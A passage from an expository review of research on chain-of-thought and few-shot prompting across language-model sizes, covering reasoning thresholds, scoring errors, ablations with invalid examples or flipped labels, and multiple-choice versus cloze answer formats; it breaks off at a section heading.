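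Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested 23 models, including versions of GPT-2, SmolLM2, OpenELM, TinyLlama, Stable LM and Gemma 2. They used multiple-choice commonsense questions and problems that required deducing a conclusion from stated premises. Performance improved markedly above about 1.6 billion parameters. The larger models were better at writing proofs in response to chain-of-thought prompts, especially proofs that needed many steps.

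This is a task threshold under one kind of prompt. Hsiao and Dutta did not test the models on the deductive problems with direct-answer prompts, so their results can't show whether written steps help a 2-billion-parameter model or hurt a 500-million-parameter one.

Only a few models determine where the line falls, and their sizes are unevenly spaced. SmolLM2 has no version between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and OpenELM, an exception to the general pattern, has none between 1.1 and 3 billion. The largest GPT-2, from 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters and falls just below the line, while the largest SmolLM2, from 2024, falls just above it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, and Hugging Face trained the largest SmolLM2 on 11 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much. A line between these two models could therefore reflect their training data as easily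 as their size.

Hsiao and Dutta's later workshop paper, *Analysis of Emergence of Reasoning in Language Models*, covers models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and gives more weight to causes other than size. It links success on prompts with worked examples to layer width, the number of attention heads, and the amount, diversity and long-range coherence of the training text. The order of the examples also mattered. When the prompt had no examples, deeper models and models with extra training on instructions and code did better. Public model families differ in most of these respects at once, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

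### Worked examples and a scoring error

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* whether worked examples still help when the prompt already tells the model to reason in steps. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, and several others, including the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. They used only instruction-tuned versions because base models often produced repetitive text or failed to follow the prompt. The test problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

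Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using standard mathematical markup. The zero-shot condition was therefore zero-shot chain of thought, and the study had no direct-answer condition.

Examples seemed to help at first because the evaluation software, OpenCompass, took the last number in the output as the answer, even if the model had boxed a different one. If a model had boxed 9 for the apple problem and then mentioned that the cafeteria started with 23 apples, OpenCompass would have taken 23 as the answer and marked it wrong. Models that had seen the eight examples from 2022 tended to copy the examples' closing sentence, which put the answer last.

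Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, and zero-shot accuracy rose above accuracy with examples. They had corrected only the zero-shot scores, so the comparison was uneven. They then applied the correction to every condition and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as the most complex ones or those most similar to the question. Most of the stronger models were about as accurate with examples as without them, or less accurate. When they varied the number of examples for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, the occasional gains on GSM8K were only about 0.2 points. On MATH, nearly every set of examples lowered the score.

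To find out what the examples had contributed under the faulty scoring, Cheng and colleagues masked parts of them. They replaced the question in each example with "xxx", then the question and the working, and finally everything, including the closing words "So the answer is". Accuracy fell as they masked more, returning to the uncorrected zero-shot level when everything was masked. Since the scoring error had depressed that level, the examples must have helped largely by getting the models to put answers in a form the scoring could recognize. But masking the working lowered accuracy even when the closing words remained. Either the models had learned something from the working, or they had been copying the style of the whole solution and not just its last line.

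A second round of tests, on the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, suggests that style is the explanation. Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most cases accuracy barely changed, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the words missing. Examples written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally beat the traditional examples but seldom beat using no examples. Qwen2.5 7B also gave the examples low attention weights, but this is weaker evidence because low weights spread over hundreds of tokens can still carry information.

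The result was different for some weaker models, even with corrected scoring.

| Model | Year of release | Did worked examples raise accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Yes |
| Qwen 7B | 2023 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | No |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2024 | No |

Two models with 7 billion parameters needed the examples and one with 1.5 billion did not, so parameter count did not determine which models needed them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the examples gave the weaker models intermediate steps they struggled to produce on their own. The format problem is mostly absent here, so this is fairly good evidence that a prompt can supply part of an ability.

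This finding also reverses the 2022 pattern, in which worked examples helped only the larger models. The two findings are compatible because their baselines differ. There may be a level of ability below which a model can't follow worked examples, and a higher one above which it does as well with a plain instruction. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM seems to have been between the two, since it gained far more from examples than from the instruction alone.

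Two prompts can get nearly equal scores but fail on different problems. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 problems with both prompts. It solved 86% of the problems with each prompt and 93% with at least one of them. Some of that gain would probably appear with any second attempt, so it doesn't show that the examples brought out a new ability.

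### Small models that already write steps

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included a prompt containing only the question when they tested three models on GSM8K: Mathstral 7B, which Mistral AI tuned for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy (%). The human-written examples come from GSM8K's training problems, and the model-written ones are correct solutions that each model produced when told to think step by step.

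| Model | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | 8 human-written examples | 8 model-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 |

The instruction added 2.3 points for each of the first two models and 14.1 for Llama. One sample question suggests why Llama gained more. Asked how much water remained after someone mixed two drinks and spilled some, Llama began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15 partway through, and then returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the steps first and answered 15. A bare question is still partly a test of direct answering for Llama, and the instruction helps by putting the steps before the answer.

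Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by more than 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the distraction of imitating an unfamiliar style while solving the problem. The model-written examples avoided most of the loss, which fits that explanation. The case is weaker for Qwen. The paper's text gives its best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, but the results include a score of 87.6% with four examples, only a point below its score with the question alone.

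The study also shows how much the scoring method can affect results, because it scored the same solutions in two ways. One method searched for the marker that GSM8K places before each answer. The other asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second. With sixteen examples, it scored 81.1% and 84.5%. The model therefore appears to learn arithmetic from the prompt when scored by the first method, but gets slightly worse when scored by the second.

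*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes, with results for 20 models on seven tests, with and without the step-by-step instruction. The table gives accuracy (%) on two of the tests for the 11 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

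| Model | GSM8K, bare question | GSM8K, with instruction | OpenBookQA, bare question | OpenBookQA, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.9 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 47.6 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 75.5 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 75.9 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 80.4 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 52.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 31.8 | 50.0 |
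| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6 | 73.6 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.6 | 78.4 | 68.6 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.6 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Granite 3.2 2B | 59.9 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 51.0 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 64.4 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 62.8 |

On GSM8K, the instruction raised the scores of nine of the 11 models, with a median gain of about 1 point. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, and the two Granite models with 2 billion parameters gained the most. If the instruction still hurts models below some size on these problems, that size must be under 2 billion parameters, at least for models like these. But the bare-question scores already reflect any steps the models wrote without the instruction, so a small gain doesn't mean that steps no longer matter.

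Llama 3.1 8B gained half a point in the study by Khan and colleagues and 14 points in the study by Pushkin and colleagues, on the same test set with nearly the same instruction. Khan and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and a different layout and scoring program, which may account for the difference. Whatever the cause, a gain of a few points in a single study is weak evidence of where a threshold lies.

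The OpenBookQA scores are harder to believe. The instruction appears to lower Gemma 2 2B's score by 50 points, to near chance, and raise Llama 3.2 3B's by 28. The scoring program took the first text that looked like an answer, which on this test meant a capital letter. It could therefore record A for a chain of thought that discusses option A before choosing C, or that merely opens a sentence with the word "A". Khan and colleagues did not analyze the errors, but misread answers seem a likelier explanation than a sudden loss of knowledge of elementary science.

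Khan and colleagues mainly proposed giving the model a role, such as an expert mathematician. Llama 3.1 8B's score on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, rose from 51.6% to 60.2% when the prompt included a role along with the request for steps. However, they report only the best role and placement for each model and test, and selecting these after seeing the scores inflates the gain.

### How many examples models of different sizes can use

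In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) varied the number of examples from zero to eight for five models. The task was to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with no written steps, so it tests the use of examples more than reasoning. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed articles and false matches.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
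| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

One example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.34, close to the level of the much larger models. As with GPT-3's two-digit addition, a single example can hardly have taught the task, so the model must already have been able to apply the categories but failed to answer in the required form. With eight examples, it lost nearly all of the gain. Llama 3.3 70B did best with no examples. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to distinguish from chance with 200 articles (p = 0.23 and 0.12).

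For Llama 3.1 8B, Dwivedi and Soni report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 10.98, which is far too high. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. If the model classified about 53% of articles correctly in one condition and 87% in the other, d would be about 0.8, which is still a large effect. The published values roughly match the difference divided by the uncertainty of the average instead.

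The scoring method also affected these results. With five examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.256 under an earlier scoring program and 0.785 under the revised one. Dwivedi and Soni say the first program missed labels inside longer sentences. But the code they print would have found such labels, so the cause is unclear, and the revised scores also call for some caution.

*The Few-shot Dilemma* by Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on classifying software requirements, and longer prompts again had mixed effects that model size alone would not have predicted. On the larger of two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then declined, as did GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, while Mistral 7B kept improving.

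*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) found a clearer link to size, but in models fine-tuned to extract relations between people, places and other entities from text. Including two examples in the prompts raised the F1 of the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 by 14 to 21 points (on a scale of 100), but raised that of three 3-billion-parameter models by less than 2 on average. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* interprets this mainly as a sign that the small model came to need the examples at test time without learning the task better.

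### Fewer parameters, but no less training

The small models of 2024 to 2026 differ from the models of 2022 in several ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that the model size needed for chain of thought is shrinking as understanding of the methods grows and as developers fine-tune models for it. Only the first of these changes, which affects how people use models, could count as an effect of prompting, because fine-tuning changes the models themselves.

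The amount of training data has changed the most. Tang and colleagues list 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, fifty times as many as GPT-3 had. Its training compute was about:

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

This is more than twice the compute of GPT-3, although the model has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The same formula gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. That is close to the 1.3 × 10²³ of the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, where chain of thought began to help in 2022, although SmolLM2 has a fortieth of the parameters. The two models were given different tests, so the comparison doesn't measure the shift, but it shows how much of the apparent fall could come from measuring scale in parameters.

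The training text also contains more worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that recent models were trained on so many that they no longer need examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning experiments could test the effect of task-specific data in pretraining.

Instruction tuning is easier to isolate, because developers often release a model both with and without it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared six such pairs on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Tuning improved the overall score in all six, by 0.012 to 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1. The tuned Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.632, while the untuned 7B version scored 0.600. On this task, tuning made up for being less than half the size, with no change in the prompt. The task needs little reasoning, so the effect on word problems could be larger or smaller.

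### Old weights with new prompts

To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one at a time. They could measure the effect of prompting by comparing prompts from 2022 with the best current ones on a series of 2022 models, keeping the weights fixed. Running the same prompts on recent models of the same sizes would then show how much training contributed. Both sets of models should also answer directly, and the same program should score all the answers.

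Outsiders can't run these comparisons on the models used to identify the original threshold. Google never released the weights of LaMDA or PaLM, and OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in 2024. Meta's OPT series, from 2022, is public and runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but none of the studies above used it.

Separating the effects of pretraining, continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning requires training new models. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this in *EvoLM*, training more than 100 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Testing each of those models with several prompts would show which stage of training makes worked examples unnecessary.

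Some existing results come close to the prompting side of the comparison, and in them chain-of-thought prompts did not make older small models competent at word problems. Hsiao and Dutta gave such prompts to GPT-2, whose weights date from 2019, three years before chain-of-thought prompting. Every version of the model still fell below their threshold. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested stayed below 7% on MultiArith with either the step-by-step instruction or worked examples.

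The GSM8K scores from Khan and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the effects of weights and prompt. Mistral 7B, whose first version dates from 2023, scored 34.3% on a bare question and 42.4% with the instruction. Qwen2.5 7B, from 2024, scored 84.5% both ways. With the same prompt, changing the model raised the score by 42 to 50 points, while adding the instruction raised it by 8 at most. The two models come from different companies and differ in far more than their age. Neither had to answer directly, so the comparison understates how much written steps contribute. The scores still suggest that training accounts for most of the improvement at this size.

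## Ablation experiments on what the examples contribute

Comparing models of different sizes shows at what scale a prompt helps, but not which part of the prompt is responsible. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or corrupt one part, such as the equations in the worked examples, and keep the rest. If the gain disappears, that part mattered. A model that still improves when the examples contain false reasoning can't have learned correct reasoning from them.

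The share of the gain that survives is:

share = (A − D) / (F − D)

where D is accuracy with direct answers, F is accuracy with the full prompt, and A is accuracy with the altered prompt. If D is 10%, F is 50% and A is 40%, three quarters of the gain survives. Some papers report A/F instead, which would be 80% here. That ratio is more flattering because it includes problems the model could solve without the steps. Neither measure reveals much about a model that gains nothing from the full prompt, and this has determined which models researchers test.

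### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompting with three altered prompts. In the first, the examples gave only an equation before the answer. In the second, they replaced that equation with a row of dots, one for each character. In the third, they gave the reasoning after the answer. The table shows accuracy (%) for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easy word problems that includes MultiArith.

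| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Sports sentences | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Row of dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 |

The equation-only result shows that chain of thought does more on GSM8K than get the model to write an equation. On the easier problems in SVAMP and MAWPS, writing only an equation preserves 78% and 47% of the gain, respectively. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too complicated to turn directly into an equation. In one question, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, confusing minutes with points and also getting the sum wrong.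 With a chain of thought, it correctly calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

The experiment with dots shows that writing more before the answer does not automatically help. But the rows of dots were only as long as an equation, and nobody had trained LaMDA to use them, so extra computation could still be part of why reasoning steps help.

When the examples give the reasoning after the answer, the prompt contains the same information, but nearly all of the gain disappears. The model therefore has to write the steps before it answers, and the examples don't help simply by reminding it of relevant knowledge. This is clearest on the last-letter task, where the examples spell out the whole procedure and the model still scored zero. The test doesn't show where the method came from, because a model might learn a procedure from the prompt but be unable to carry it out without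 writing the steps.

Wei and colleagues describe the same pattern for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K but show it only in a chart. They give exact figures for a robot-planning test, on which PaLM scored 80.8% with direct answers, 74.2% with dots in place of reasoning, 83.3% with reasoning after the answer and 91.7% with chain of thought.

### Random labels in classification

The content of examples is easiest to corrupt in classification, where each example is a text with a label, such as a film review marked "positive". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in 16 examples with labels drawn at random. They tested six models, from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. They used each model both to predict the label from the text and to score how well each label predicts the text.

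Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Removing either the texts or the labels, so that the examples were no longer text-label pairs, lowered scores to about the level reached with no examples, or below it.

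Min and colleagues concluded that the models already associated positive reviews with the word "positive" and that the examples mainly showed what kind of text and labels to expect. If so, ordinary zero-shot scores underestimate what models know, and estimates based on them of the scale at which models can do a task are too high. Pairing unlabeled texts with random labels recovers most of the few-shot score without labeled data.

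Some results differ from the averages. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. On many classification datasets, GPT-J, GPT-2 and another model with 6.7 billion parameters did no better than guessing when they predicted labels directly, even with correct examples. Their accuracy could not fall much further, so we can infer almost nothing from a small drop about how those models use labels.

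Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels. With two categories, about half of the random labels are right, and the examples contain no consistent rule that contradicts what the model learned in training. Flipping every label is a stronger test because it creates such a rule. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* cites *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), which found that flipped labels substantially lower classification scores. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels.

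Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested how the effect of the examples' labels depends on model scale. They flipped the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and PaLM's fell as low as 31%. These low scores are evidence that the larger models learned from the prompt, because they had to override what they knew about the words.

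Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no clue to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. On hate-speech detection, its accuracy jumped between 8 and 62 billion.

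Size explains only part of these results. With flipped labels, the largest original GPT-3 model never fell below chance, but text-davinci-002, which is probably the same size, did. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score with the labels "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. Yet the tuned PaLM models were worse than the untuned ones at following flipped labels. Tuning seems to have made the models better at learning new labels but more reliant on the meanings of familiar ones.

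### False reasoning in the worked examples

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested worked examples much as Min and colleagues had tested labels. They rewrote the steps in every example so that they no longer led logically to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many remain after they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, which is how many more the sister has than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, although the 6 appears nowhere in the problem.

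They also shuffled the contents of valid steps and, in a separate test, replaced them with steps about a different problem. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on many tasks, including arithmetic with written steps.

| Examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
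| Valid steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Steps about another problem | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

When the examples contained invalid reasoning steps, text-davinci-002 kept 73% of its gain, PaLM 76%, text-davinci-003 92% and Flan-PaLM all of it. The models did not imitate the bad logic. When text-davinci-002 got a problem right, its steps were almost always sound, and it made the same kinds of errors as with valid examples. The valid and invalid examples produced different results on 196 of the 800 problems, and the model was right on 62 of those with the invalid examples.

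Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to reason during pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed them what their output should look like. But their invalid examples still gave some useful information, because they used the numbers in the question and ended with correct answers. The large loss from irrelevant steps also doesn't prove that relevant steps teach a method. In 15 of the 20 text-davinci-002 outputs that Wang and colleagues read from that condition, the model copied the examples' irrelevance to the question and wrote about unrelated topics.

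Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on a harder benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, with three examples per task. It consists of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. One invalid example reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Average scores across all the tasks were highest with valid steps, slightly lower with invalid steps, and lowest with direct answers, though the ranking varied from task to task.

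While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published examples for at least three of the tasks already contained errors, even though the prompts had worked. In one example, −41 became −61 partway through a multiplication, and the result was correct only for −41.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and they picked it because it had gained the most from chain of thought in earlier results. Their printed example of invalid logic also includes a correct reminder to evaluate brackets first and to apply "not" before "and" and "or". A model could learn part of the method from that reminder and ignore the faulty step.

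In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) chose the 62-billion-parameter PaLM as the smallest model with significant gains from chain of thought on a range of reasoning tasks. On GSM8K it scored 10.1% with direct answers and 27.4% with chain of thought. It scored 24.4% when the examples contained false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, and 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers. Examples with words but no equations gave 21.5%, while examples with equations but no words gave 10.0%, no better than direct answers. Even this model, near the bottom of the size range where chain of thought helped, kept about 83% of its gain when the equations in the examples were false.

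False content did much more harm on the sports task. Each example names a player's sport and the sport an action belongs to, then labels the sentence plausible if the two match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put in the wrong sports, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, well below the 71.1% for direct answers. A word problem with a wrong sum still shows the general approach, but the sports examples depend on correct facts to show their rule. Without those facts, the model seems to have failed to identify what to compare.

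The length of the steps can also matter. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) found that shortening the steps in the examples considerably reduced accuracy even when they kept the key information, while longer chains still helped when they included misleading information. A more concise style lowered LaMDA's GSM8K score from 14.3% to 11.1% but raised its SVAMP score from 36.7% to 38.7%.

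### Errors in a small model's working

Corruption tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters mostly change the working for the test question itself rather than the examples. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In some solutions they planted an error, such as 9 × 4 = 15. These errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%, and larger models' by far less. Skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by about 10%, and irrelevant extra sentences reduced accuracy by at most 6%.

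A model can ignore a false equation in an example, but it has to build on one in the working unless it detects the mistake. The results suggest that small models use the steps already in the working and seldom correct them. This could help explain why chain of thought hurt the small models of 2022, which made many arithmetic errors of their own.

Such tests can also mislead. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete solutions and corrupted the last third. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When he first deleted only the sentence stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Given correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, several 7-billion-parameter models got almost nothing right, whereas Qwen2.5 32B adopted the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. The solutions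 into which Aravindan and Kejriwal introduced arithmetic errors stopped before the final answer, so copying it can't explain their result.

### Pattern-finding tasks where written steps hurt

Ablations usually start from a task on which chain of thought helps, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied tasks on which it does not. The prompt gives several pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new input. In a simple case, the prompt might show 2, 7, 4 becoming 4, 7, 2, followed by another list to transform. The nine datasets include grid puzzles such as ARC, translation into artificial languages, and transformations of number lists.

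Zheng and colleagues found that direct answering beat chain of thought by an average of 5.1 points across 16 models. Two more elaborate ways of prompting for reasoning did even worse than chain of thought. Direct answering's lead over chain of thought was largest on the grid puzzles and other symbolic tasks, and it grew with more examples on the two datasets where the number varied from 3 to 15. Chain of thought hurt smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B most, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sometimes did about equally well with either method.

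One possible cause is that the reasoning steps put distance between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. They also moved the models' own reasoning in front of the examples and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy improved substantially but remained below that of ordinary direct answering. Distance therefore explains part of the loss, but not all of it, because on two datasets the filler did less harm than real reasoning, even when the filler was longer.

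The content of the reasoning was also a problem. On number lists and an artificial language, models were better at applying a rule they had been given than at working one out from the examples. In the artificial language, they found the rule and also applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet with chain of thought they got 16.7% of the answers right. Many of those correct answers must have followed a wrong statement of the rule.

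Zheng and colleagues attribute these answers to the implicit reasoning that also produces direct answers. Among the correct chain-of-thought answers, cases where direct answering succeeded and the stated rule was wrong outnumbered cases where direct answering failed and the stated rule was right, by 7.5 to 1 on number lists and 3.6 to 1 on the artificial language. Some imbalance is expected, since models answered correctly without chain of thought more often than they stated the right rule. But the results show that a model can apply a pattern that it fails to state.

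Reasoning models of the time had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, o1-mini 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models that answered directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4% with about a fortieth of the output. Later reasoning models may do better. The examples in this study also contained no worked steps, so the models had to discover the rule as well as describe it. Examples that stated the rule might have produced a different result.

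### Latent ability, supplied method or readable answers

The ablations on word problems suggest that large models have a latent ability to reason. These models kept most of their gain when the examples contained invalid reasoning, and they still wrote sound steps. More readable final answers can't explain this. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of the correct intermediate numbers that text-davinci-002 produced, which fell only from 43.9% with valid examples to 39.8% with invalid ones. They describe the examples as showing an output format, by which they mean a way of working through a problem. This changes what the model computes as well as how a program scores it.

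The evidence that prompts supply content comes from other tasks. A model could not learn from pretraining that "foo" stands for a negative review in a particular prompt, and the sports examples stopped helping when their facts were false. The last-letter task might be another case, but Wang and colleagues left it out because every step follows the same template, so their methods of corrupting steps would not apply. None of these studies corrupted the examples for that task, which had the largest gains of 2022. On pattern-finding tasks, models show more of their ability when they answer directly, so a chart made only with chain of thought would place the threshold for those tasks at too large a scale.

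Most of this evidence comes from large models. Wang and colleagues tried the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but excluded it because chain of thought barely helped it. Min and colleagues included models below 10 billion parameters, but only for tasks without written steps. The tests with masked examples on Qwen2.5 addressed the question more directly, though those models no longer needed examples once the scoring was corrected.

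Results from the large models may not hold for smaller ones. The two highest-scoring models, text-davinci-003 and Flan-PaLM, were also the least affected by invalid steps, which suggests that weaker models depend more on what the examples contain. However, PaLM scored lower than text-davinci-002 and kept a slightly larger share of its gain when the steps were invalid. The best candidates for a direct test are Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, two of the small models that still benefited from worked examples in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. If invalid examples helped them as much as valid ones, they too would have needed the examples only as a prompt to write steps. If the gain vanished, the examples had probably been supplying the method.

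## Wording, layout and answer format

Besides changing what the examples contain, as ablations do, researchers can keep the content and change only the form of the question, for instance by having the model pick a letter instead of scoring the text of each answer. For small models, this choice can determine whether a test detects any knowledge.

### One science question in two formats

ARC is a collection of grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set. One question is which factor is most likely to give a person a fever, and the right answer is bacteria in the bloodstream. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the four options after the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The scoring program counts the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

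In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The program adds each option in turn and calculates how probable the model finds its text:

ln P(a | q) = Σ ln P(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

where q is the question and a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of answer a. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total, and long answers tend to lose whatever they say. The table shows the problem with invented log-probabilities. The character counts include the space before each answer.

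| Option | ln P with the question | Characters | ln P per character | ln P without the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a leg muscle relaxing after exercise | −25.9 | 37 | −0.70 | −28.0 | 2.1 |
| a bacterial population in the bloodstream | −25.2 | 42 | −0.60 | −30.2 | 5.0 |
| several viral particles on the skin | −23.4 | 36 | −0.65 | −26.5 | 3.1 |
| carbohydrates being digested in the stomach | −35.2 | 44 | −0.80 | −36.0 | 0.8 |

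The raw total is highest for the viral particles, the shortest option. Dividing by length gives the right answer, as does subtracting the log-probability of the same text after the bare word "Answer:" (last column). The subtraction removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question.

The choice of correction matters most for models near chance, which is 25% here. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, scored 26.1% on ARC-Challenge with the raw total, 28.4% per character and 31.4% with the subtraction. Whether this model appears able to do the task at all therefore depends partly on the arithmetic applied to its output. Corrections can also mislead. On a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters raised the same model's score from 56.6% to 61.1% only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

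### Fifteen base models in both formats

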